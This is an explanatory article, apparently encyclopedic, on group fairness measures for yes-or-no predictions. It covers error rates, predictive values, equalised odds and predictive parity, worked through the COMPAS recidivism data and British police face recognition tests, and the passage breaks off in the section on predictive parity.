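# Group differences in error rates and predictive values as measures of algorithmic fairness

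## The four possible results of a yes-or-no prediction, counted for each group

Algorithmic fairness studies whether automated predictions about people treat different groups fairly. Many of these predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a disease. Banks, hospitals and courts act on these predictions, which are sometimes wrong. If the errors affect one race or sex more often, that is at least a reason to investigate. Anyone who later learns what was true of each person can check for such a difference.

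The two main ways to check use error rates and predictive values. Error rates measure how often the system is wrong about people with the same actual outcome, such as the share of borrowers who repaid whom it had marked as future defaulters. Predictive values measure how often a given prediction is right, such as the share of borrowers marked as future defaulters who went on to default. The two measures can give very different results. In 2016 they supported opposite conclusions about a risk score used in American courts, and researchers have argued ever since about which of them bears on fairness.

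### The table and its rates

Y is the true outcome, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Ŷ is the prediction, and A is the person's group, defined by an attribute such as race or sex. A person with Ŷ = 1 is "flagged". Everyone in a group falls into one of four cells according to their values of Y and Ŷ.

| | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual negative (Y = 0) | true negative (TN) | false positive (FP) |
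| Actual positive (Y = 1) | false negative (FN) | true positive (TP) |

The "positive" outcome can be good or bad for the person concerned. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) often uses Y = 1 for an outcome people hope for, such as admission to a college. When the task is to identify high-risk people, it is common to call the bad outcome positive, as the textbook chapter *Classification* points out. A false positive therefore helps the person in some settings and harms them in others. In hiring, it is an unqualified applicant who gets the job, while in a criminal court it is a defendant who was marked as a risk but would have stayed out of trouble.

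Many systems produce a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a positive outcome is, and flag everyone whose score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold moves people out of the flagged column but doesn't change their row, because each person's row depends on the actual outcome.

The base rate, p, is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, or (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). Six other rates can be calculated from the same four counts.

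| Rate | Denominator | Formula | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | actual positives | TP / (TP + FN) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | actual positives | FN / (TP + FN) | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1) |
| True negative rate (TNR) | actual negatives | TN / (TN + FP) | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 0) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | actual negatives | FP / (TN + FP) | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) |
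| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged people | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | unflagged people | TN / (TN + FN) | P(Y = 0 given Ŷ = 0) |

TPR, FNR, TNR and FPR each divide by a row total, so they measure how often the system made a given prediction among people with the same true outcome. PPV and NPV divide by a column total, so they measure how often the prediction was correct among people who received the same one. *Classification* describes the step from one kind of rate to the other as a swap of event and condition. The TPR is the chance of a flag given a positive outcome, and the PPV is the chance of a positive outcome given a flag. The two rates within a row add up to 1, so the FPR determines the TNR. The PPV does not determine the NPV in this way, because the PPV covers people who were flagged and the NPV covers people who were not.

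Other fields call the TPR sensitivity or recall, the TNR specificity, and the PPV precision. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) and much of the literature use "error rates" to mean only the FPR and the FNR.

Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, and it can be high for a useless system. *Classification* gives the example of a system that predicts, for every individual, that they will not die in traffic next year. Its predictions are nearly always correct, but they do not help in judging anyone's risk.

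### The COMPAS counts

The best-known numbers in this field concern COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software from the company Northpointe, now called equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when the police book them into jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued in *Machine Bias*, an article for the American newsroom ProPublica, that software of this kind was biased against Black people.

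The data came from Broward County, Florida, where judges use the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the county's sheriff supplied the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches at random and found that 3.75% were wrong. After they dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 people remained, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

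The counts depend on the definitions of "high risk" and "reoffended". Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. So "high risk" in this debate includes many people with scores Northpointe labels "medium". "Reoffended" means a new arrest within two years, excluding arrests for traffic tickets, some municipal violations and missed court hearings. An arrest is only a proxy for an offence, and an error in how ProPublica assembled the sample inflated the share of reoffenders, but neither affects the arithmetic.

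| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | Black, all | White, not flagged | White, flagged | White, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (Y = 0) | 990 | 805 | 1,795 | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest (Y = 1) | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| All | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The FPR is 805 / 1,795, or 44.8%, for Black defendants and 349 / 1,488, or 23.5%, for white defendants. The other rates are calculated the same way. The last two columns show the gap in two forms, both calculated from unrounded rates.

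| | Black | White | Black minus white (points) | Black divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | +12.1 | 1.31 |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% | +24.0 | 1.69 |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% | +19.7 | 1.38 |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 | 0.59 |
| TNR | 55.2% | 76.5% | −21.4 | 0.72 |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | +21.4 | 1.91 |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | +3.8 | 1.06 |
| NPV | 65.0% | 71.2% | −6.1 | 0.91 |

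Comparing accuracy alone would have hidden nearly all of these differences. The score was correct for 63.8% of Black defendants and 67.0% of white defendants. But false positives outnumbered false negatives among Black defendants (805 to 532), while the reverse was true among white defendants (349 to 461).

Denominators are easy to confuse, and confusing them can reverse the finding. The score flagged 805 Black defendants whom the police did not arrest again. They make up 44.8% of the Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37.0% of the Black defendants with a flag. For the 349 white defendants in the same position, the figures are 23.5% and 40.9%. Black defendants therefore fared much worse among people who were not rearrested, while white defendants fared slightly worse among people who were flagged. ProPublica made this mistake later in 2016, when it wrote that 45 percent "of black, higher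 risk defendants were misclassified", against 23 percent of white defendants with comparable scores. Those are the percentages for defendants who were not rearrested. The correct figures for higher-risk defendants are 37% and 41%.

When positives are rare, the two denominators differ much more. COMPAS also has a score for violent reoffending, and at the same cut-off it flagged 1,043 Black defendants who had no new arrest for a violent crime. That is 38% of Black defendants without such an arrest and 79% of the Black defendants flagged. The chance that a flag is mistaken is the 79%, and quoting the 38% instead would understate it by about half.

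### Gaps as differences and as ratios

A gap between two groups can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Than (2026) argues for ratios in *No-Free-Fairness*. Error rates of 0.51 and 0.50 differ by 0.01, and so do error rates of 0.02 and 0.01, even though the groups in the first pair are practically alike and one group in the second pair suffers the error twice as often as the other.

British police can use face recognition to search a national database for faces that resemble a submitted photograph. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, any candidate the search returns above a similarity threshold is a false positive, as NPL (2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, explains. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, analysts found that the false positive rate at a lower setting of the tool was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects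 and 5.5% for Black subjects. (The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.) The difference between the rates for Black and white subjects is about 5.5 percentage points, a quarter of the COMPAS gap in the FPR. The ratio is nearly 140, against 1.9 for COMPAS, so which system is more unequal depends on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio.

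Ratios are unstable at very low rates. If both groups almost never suffer an error, a few cases can double the ratio, so Than replaces the rate in the denominator with a chosen value c whenever that rate falls below c. Whether a tiny rate is negligible depends partly on how often the system runs. *FRTE Demographics*, a comparison of face recognition algorithms by the American standards institute NIST, sets each threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match, and it still reports the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's. At that level, a difference in percentage points would look like zero to most readers, but it can still matter because a search through a large database may involve a great many comparisons.

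A disparity can also appear to be shrinking when measured as a difference but growing when measured as a ratio. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and white infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. Both rates fell, but the white rate fell proportionally faster. Moonesinghe and Beckles advise looking at both measures, which seems right, since the fall in deaths and the widening ratio are both real.

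COMPAS shows the same thing when the threshold moves. When ProPublica repeated its analysis counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the FPR fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference roughly halved, from 21 points to 11, but the ratio rose from 1.9 to about 3. With the lower cut-off, white defendants who were not rearrested were 1.4 times as likely as their Black counterparts to avoid being flagged; with the higher one, they were about 1.1 times as likely. So a stricter threshold makes the inequality look larger as a ratio of false positive rates and smaller as a ratio of true negative rates, although both describe the same people. *Race and Mortality Revisited* finds this pattern throughout research on health disparities: as an outcome becomes rarer or more common, the relative gaps in the good and bad outcomes tend to change in opposite directions.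 The difference in percentage points is the same size whichever outcome one counts.

Conventions for how large a gap may be can give conflicting results, because some use ratios and others use differences. American employment regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 of another's. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference below 0.1 in the share of each group receiving a positive prediction as broadly acceptable, and calls this a research convention with no legal force. Shares of 5% and 2% differ by less than 0.1 but fail the four-fifths rule, while shares of 90% and 75% satisfy the rule but differ by more than 0.1. The same paper warns that whether a high or low ratio is harmful depends on the outcome being predicted. A low ratio is bad for a minority when the system predicts who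 will pass the bar exam, but a high ratio is bad when it predicts who will default on a loan.

### What "observational" means

Every rate so far comes from counting how many people share a given true outcome, prediction and group. Hardt (2017), in *CS 294*, a lecture for a course on fairness in machine learning, calls a fairness criterion observational if it is a property of the joint distribution of these three things and the person's features, such as age or criminal record. A joint distribution gives the share of people with each possible combination. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) uses the word the same way. Hardt, Price and Srebro had earlier defined a narrower class, which they called "oblivious", that depends only on the outcome, the group and the prediction or score. The rates in the tables meet this narrower definition, and "observational" will have the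 narrower sense from here on.

For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, the joint distribution has eight entries. In the Broward data, the 805 Black false positives are 13.1% of the 6,150 Black and white defendants, and the other seven counts convert to shares in the same way. Anyone with these shares can compute an observational measure without access to the software. This is an advantage because, as Hardt and colleagues note, the formula behind a score and the data used to build it are often secret. But the measure is the same for any two systems with the same eight shares, however differently they work and whatever history lies behind the outcomes.

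### The dispute of 2016

ProPublica based its main charge on the rows of the table. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, against 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* reanalysed ProPublica's data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on the columns, where a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. ProPublica had published those figures too, 63% and 59%, in the same tables as the error rates. Both sides had computed their rates correctly. Hardt remarks that the charge and the defence were both observational, so anyone could confirm both from the same eight numbers.

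Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which measures were relevant. Northpointe, as ProPublica quotes it, held that the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge has a defendant's score but does not know whether the defendant will be rearrested, and wants to know how likely that is given the score. The company also argued that an unbiased scoring rule naturally produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, given their higher rate of new arrests, but said this was only part of the explanation. The score had flagged 59% of Black defendants, while 51% were arrested again, and 35% of white defendants, while 39% were arrested again.

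That last comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on the threshold ProPublica chose. A higher threshold would flag a smaller share of each group without changing either base rate, so the apparent overprediction for Black defendants could shrink or vanish with no change in the scores. The gap in false positive rates did remain at a threshold of 8, and the objection on behalf of defendants doesn't depend on the comparison. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and biased from that of the defendant. A defendant who would not have been arrested again belongs to the row of actual negatives whatever the score, and in that row the chance of being flagged was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

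## Comparing true and false positive rates: equalised odds and equal opportunity

The objection on behalf of defendants rests on comparing people from different groups who had the same true outcome, and so fall in the same row of the table. Hardt and colleagues generalised this comparison into a criterion called equalised odds. A prediction satisfies it if the prediction is independent of group given the true outcome. This means that among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group does not help to guess what the system predicted.

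Independence given the outcome means that P(Ŷ = ŷ given Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, whatever the values of ŷ and y. A yes-or-no prediction has four combinations of ŷ and y, but the chances of a flag and of no flag add up to 1 within each row, so two of the four conditions are redundant. With two groups, 0 and 1, that leaves:

- P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = 1), which is equal TPR
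- P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, A = 1), which is equal FPR

COMPAS fails both conditions, each by about 20 points.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires the system to flag the same share of each group regardless of the true outcomes. They objected that demographic parity lets a college admit qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, provided the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it always satisfies equalised odds.

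Equalised odds can hold when the groups receive very different shares of a benefit. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an employer with 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, 2 of them qualified. If the employer makes offers only to 8 qualified men and 1 qualified woman, the TPR is 50% and the FPR is 0% for both sexes, so equalised odds holds even though eight times as many men as women receive offers.

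Equalised odds can also hold for a useless system. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among experienced workers, it selects 600 of the 2,000 who would repay and 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. Among young workers, it selects 60 of 200 and 540 of 1,800. The true and false positive rates are therefore 30% in both groups, no better than drawing lots. Equalised odds requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they can be.

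### One-sided versions and other names

Equalised odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates.

These criteria have several names. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equalised odds "error rate balance", and others call it "disparate mistreatment" or "conditional procedure accuracy equality". Equal opportunity is also called "false negative error rate balance", and predictive equality "false positive error rate balance". "Separation" is the general form of equalised odds and covers scores as well as yes-or-no predictions.

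Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates and predictive equality only false positive rates, so each can hold while the groups differ on the other rate. In an extreme example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a hiring system satisfies equal opportunity by selecting one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, but it also selects 94 of 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. In another of their examples, with twelve applicants, the false positive rate is 50% for both sexes, so predictive equality holds, but the system selects three of five qualified men and only one of three qualified women.

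### Who loses from each gap

Whether a higher true or false positive rate helps or harms a group depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an example of loan applicants from an orange and a blue group, where a flag means the applicant is predicted to repay.

| | Would repay | Flagged among them (TPR) | Would default | Flagged among them (FPR) |
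|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Blue | 20 | 8 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |

If a flag means that the bank grants a loan, the blue group is worse off, because 60% of its creditworthy members get no loan, compared with 30% in the orange group. If the same counts describe a fraud detector and a flag leads to an investigation, the orange group is worse off. The people with the clearest complaint are then the innocent people under investigation, who make up 40% of the innocent in the orange group and 20% in the blue group.

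Makhlouf and colleagues consider equal opportunity the better check when a positive prediction is desirable, as in hiring or admission, because fairness then depends mostly on false negatives. They prefer predictive equality when a positive prediction is undesirable, as in firing or criminal risk assessment, where fairness depends mostly on false positives.

The rule works for the person whose case the system judges, but the decision often affects others too. Makhlouf and colleagues say that, in criminal risk assessment, releasing a guilty person is less serious than locking up an innocent one. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative in this setting at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. The two claims are compatible if the first concerns the defendant and the second concerns everybody, including the victims of later crimes. Choosing between the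 one-sided criteria therefore involves deciding whose losses to count.

The same kind of risk score can be used to impose a burden or to offer help. Chouldechova notes that Pennsylvania and Virginia allow risk scores in sentencing, where being flagged is a burden, while American federal courts use a score called the PCRA to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. If Broward County had used COMPAS to decide who got help, white defendants who were later rearrested would have had the stronger complaint, because the score missed them far more often than it missed Black defendants who were later rearrested.

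Equal opportunity also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If one bank records repayment as Y = 1 and another records default as Y = 1, the first bank's TPR is the second bank's TNR. Equal opportunity at the first bank is then the same condition as predictive equality at the second. Equalised odds is unaffected because it applies to both outcomes. The name "equal opportunity" suits cases where Y = 1 is the outcome people hope for, so anyone who applies it to a system that predicts crime or default should check which outcome it refers to.

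### From a gap in rates to a gap in penalties

Chouldechova showed how error rates translate into punishment under a simple policy. Everyone with a high-risk flag receives the penalty t_max, and everyone else receives the smaller penalty t_min. For people in group a with true outcome y, the average penalty is

t_min + (t_max − t_min) × P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = a).

Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the first term. For people who do not reoffend, the probability in the formula is the FPR, so

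difference in average penalty = (t_max − t_min) × (FPR of group 1 − FPR of group 2).

For people who do reoffend, the TPR takes the place of the FPR. Suppose a flag meant twelve months in jail and no flag meant release. With the COMPAS rates, Black defendants who were not rearrested would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who were not rearrested. Among defendants who were rearrested, the difference would be 2.4 months. When t_min is zero, as it is here, the ratio of the FPRs is also the ratio of the chances of going to jail, so a Black defendant who was not rearrested would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who was not rearrested.

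The result depends on the penalty following from the flag alone, since a judge who sees other evidence can narrow or widen the difference. It also holds within subgroups, so the difference in penalty among defendants with the same number of prior offences, for example, depends on the FPR gap among those defendants. Chouldechova found that the gap is smaller in such comparisons but does not disappear. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

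She also tried a graded policy, in which the penalty rises in equal steps from t_min at a score of 1 to t_max at a score of 10. She applied both policies to the Broward defendants, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Under both, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome, except for the most serious charges, where the samples were too small to tell.

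### Scores and ROC curves

A score R satisfies separation if it is independent of group given the true outcome. In each row of the table, the whole distribution of scores must then be the same for every group.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how one group's FPR and TPR change with the threshold. Each point gives the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis when the system flags everyone with a score above a threshold t. When t is below every score, the system flags everyone and the point is (1, 1). As t rises, the point moves down and to the left until it reaches (0, 0), where the system flags nobody. A better score has a curve closer to the top left corner.

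Separation requires each threshold t to give the same point on every group's ROC curve. This is because the FPRs at all thresholds together determine the distribution of scores among actual negatives, and the TPRs do the same for actual positives. If the points agree at every t, both distributions are the same across groups, and any single threshold applied to everyone satisfies equalised odds.

Two curves can also have the same shape even though the same points on them correspond to different thresholds. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching", as opposed to "identical", and construct an example. In both groups, a measurement X has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for actual negatives and +1 for actual positives, so X satisfies separation. But 88% of one group are positives, against 12% of the other, so a lender or court could predict better by adding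 1 to X for members of the first group and subtracting 1 for members of the second. The rates for this adjusted score, calculated from the normal distribution, are as follows.

| Thresholds | High base rate: FPR | High base rate: TPR | Low base rate: FPR | Low base rate: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both groups | 50% | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 1 for the high group, −1 for the low group | 16% | 84% | 16% | 84% |

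With one threshold for everyone, the true and false positive rates each differ by nearly 48 percentage points between the groups. Separate thresholds remove both gaps, because adding a constant to the scores changes where each threshold falls on the ROC curve but not the curve itself. When the groups' curves have different shapes, separate thresholds equalise both rates only where the curves cross. Equalising them elsewhere requires other methods, which have drawbacks.

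A weaker condition compares only average scores. Garg and colleagues describe "balance for the negative class", which holds when actual negatives have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the positive class", the equivalent for actual positives. If the score can only be 0 or 1, these averages are the FPR and the TPR. Otherwise, error rates can differ widely between groups even when balance holds. If every actual negative in one group scores 5, while half of those in another group score 1 and half score 9, both averages are 5. A threshold of 7 then flags none of the first group's actual negatives and half of the second's. Balance is still the relevant condition for Chouldechova's graded policy, where the penalty rises linearly with the score, so only the average matters.

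### Reducing two gaps to one number

People who want to rank systems or set a limit often combine the two gaps in equalised odds into one number. They may use the larger absolute gap, the average of the absolute gaps, or the average of the signed gaps. The table compares these measures for four cases, in percentage points. In the last case, which is invented, one group has an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 60%, and the other has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80%.

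| | FPR gap | TPR gap | Larger gap | Average size | Signed average, FPR and TPR | Signed average, FPR and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black minus white | +21.4 | +19.7 | 21.4 | 20.6 | +20.6 | +0.8 |
| Loans, orange minus blue | +20.0 | +30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | +25.0 | −5.0 |
| Twelve job applicants, men minus women | 0.0 | +26.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | +13.3 | −13.3 |
| Invented case | +20.0 | −20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | +20.0 |

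In the invented case, the system makes more mistakes of both kinds about the first group, but the signed average of the FPR and TPR gaps is exactly zero. That average detects a system that flags one group more often among both actual positives and actual negatives, but misses one that is less accurate for one group. Averaging the signed FPR and FNR gaps instead captures the difference in accuracy but can miss the difference in flagging. For COMPAS, that average is 0.8 points, because the two gaps have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

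Averaging the sizes of the two gaps avoids cancellation but makes a gap in only one rate look smaller, as it does for the twelve job applicants. The larger gap is the safest single number for checking equalised odds, since it is zero only if both gaps are. It can't replace the two signed gaps, because it doesn't show which type of error is involved or which group has the higher error rate.

### More than two groups or outcomes

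The definition applies unchanged to any number of groups, but the number of pairs to compare grows, from three with three groups to fifteen with six. A common summary is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. Dividing groups more finely can widen this gap but never narrow it, because the rate for a large group is a weighted average of the rates for its parts. A system can therefore have equal rates across sexes and across races but a very different rate for women of one race.

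With more than two outcome classes, the TPR and FPR are not enough to define equalised odds. If a hospital system sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "can wait", equalised odds requires that, among patients who are truly urgent, the shares sorted into each class are the same for every group, and likewise for the other two true classes. For two groups, that makes six separate equalities, compared with two in the yes-or-no case. Comparing only the share sorted correctly in each class would miss some differences between groups. For example, the system might get 80% of urgent cases right in both groups but put the remaining 20% under "soon" in one group and "can wait" in the other.

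### Face recognition in British policing

Two recent tests of police software measured both rates by group at several thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the program that British forces use to search the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and the TPR is the share of these that returned the right person above the threshold. In another 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, and the FPR is the share of these that returned anybody.

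| Threshold | Asian TPR | Asian FPR | Black TPR | Black FPR | White TPR | White FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 4.0% | 99.2% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 18.6% | 99.5% | 23.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 43.7% | 99.8% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 11.6% |

The threshold determines which of the two gaps appears. At 0.80, the groups' TPRs are within one percentage point of each other, but their FPRs are far apart. At 0.90, there are no false positives, so predictive equality holds, but the TPR is 11 percentage points lower for Black subjects than for Asian subjects.

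The columns also give five points on each group's ROC curve. The curves for Asian and white subjects nearly match, although similar points on them come from very different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.85, the system found 99.2% of Asian subjects with an FPR of 0.2%, which is at least as good as its performance for white subjects at 0.75. Most of the difference between these two groups therefore comes from applying one threshold to both. The curve for Black subjects seems to lie slightly lower, with a TPR of 96.8% at an FPR of 0.6%, compared with 98.7% at 0.04% for white subjects. Separate thresholds would probably narrow that gap but not close it, though differences this small in the TPR could be due to chance.

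Splitting the ethnic groups by sex reveals larger differences in the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 2.3 percentage points by sex, about 5.5 by ethnicity and 9.9 by both together.

In these searches, a false positive harms the person in the database whose picture comes up, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would come up as the top false match if the submitted photographs had the same mix of people as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these matches and white men 29%, up from 4% in a test with equal numbers from each group. The laboratory concluded that the mix of photographs can matter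 more than the algorithm's bias. But white men were 69% of the people in the arrest figures and Black women were 1%, so Black women's share of the false matches would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

Raising the threshold lowers the FPR for everyone but also produces fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version returned fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep the biased one. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the findings relies on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer must review every match and find other evidence before acting. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, inspectors found in November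 2026 that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence. They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The second test concerns live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras, usually ten times each. With a watchlist of 180,000 and a threshold of 55, the TPR was 89% and the FPR 0.17%. Neither rate differed significantly by ethnicity, but the FPR was based on seven false alerts involving three people, too few to reveal a moderate gap. At a threshold of 40, false alerts were much more common, and the FPR was 7.0% for Black subjects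 and 0.3% for white subjects.

Here the TPR caused the police more problems than the FPR did. Essex Police, which uses the Corsight software, had also commissioned a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past its cameras in Chelmsford. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system identified about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than other participants. The force suspended its deployments. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force later settled on a threshold of 55, citing the laboratory's finding that the gap in the TPR was not significant.

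The two studies disagree less than that suggests. The laboratory also found the highest TPR among Black men, at 94%, and the lowest among white men, at 86%. Part of this difference may come from the test, since more Black volunteers attended on the day when the cameras worked best. A higher TPR makes a wanted person more likely to be arrested. But the Essex watchlists also include missing people and people at risk of harm, who benefit from a correct match, so the same gap would disadvantage some Black people on the watchlists and help others.

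Essex Police also cites its own records, which show no disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. Those records cannot show whether the TPR differs between groups, because they cover only people who triggered an alert. Calculating the TPR also requires the number of people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering one.

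## Comparing predictive values: predictive parity and calibration

Records that cover only people who triggered an alert cannot give a TPR, but they can give a PPV, because the PPV counts only flagged people. A system satisfies predictive parity if its PPV is the same in every group. For two groups, this means

P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

COMPAS comes within four percentage points of predictive parity. The corresponding condition for unflagged people is equal NPV. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) calls it "false omission rate parity", since the false omission rate is 1 minus the NPV.

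If the PPV and the NPV are both equal across groups, the true outcome is independent of group given the prediction, so the prediction satisfies sufficiency. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) calls this joint condition "conditional use accuracy equality". The word "use" refers to the position of people who act on a prediction without knowing the outcome.

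The main argument for equal predictive values is that a positive prediction should have the same evidential value whichever group the person belongs to (Hedden 2021, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*). Suppose 80% of flagged men and 60% of flagged women go on to reoffend. A judge who knows this has a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant is a man. If both figures were 70%, the defendant's sex would no longer help the judge interpret the flag.

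### From error rates to predictive values

Predictive values depend on the base rate as well as on the error rates. In a group of N people, p × N are actual positives, and the system flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The other (1 − p) × N are actual negatives, and the system flags a share of them equal to the FPR. Dividing the flagged positives by all flagged people cancels N and gives

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

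This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given the outcome into the probability of the outcome given a flag. The same reasoning for unflagged people gives

NPV = (1 − p) × TNR / ((1 − p) × TNR + p × FNR).

Suppose the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actual positives | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
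| Flagged actual negatives | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| PPV | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 160 / 320 = 0.50 |
| Unflagged actual negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Unflagged actual positives | 100 | 40 |
| NPV | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 640 / 680 = 0.94 |

The system satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its flags are correct 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. The figure is lower in the group with the lower base rate because that group has fewer positives to flag correctly and more negatives to flag by mistake.

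The formula can also be written in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

A flag multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by TPR / FPR, which is 4 in both groups. It raises the odds from 1 to 4 in one group and from 1/4 to 1 in the other. "Same evidential value" could therefore mean that the flag multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups, as it does here, or that the resulting odds are equal, as predictive parity requires.

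With fixed error rates, a higher base rate raises the PPV and lowers the NPV. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for people on parole. In their example, a flag is a prediction that the person will fail, for instance by being rearrested.

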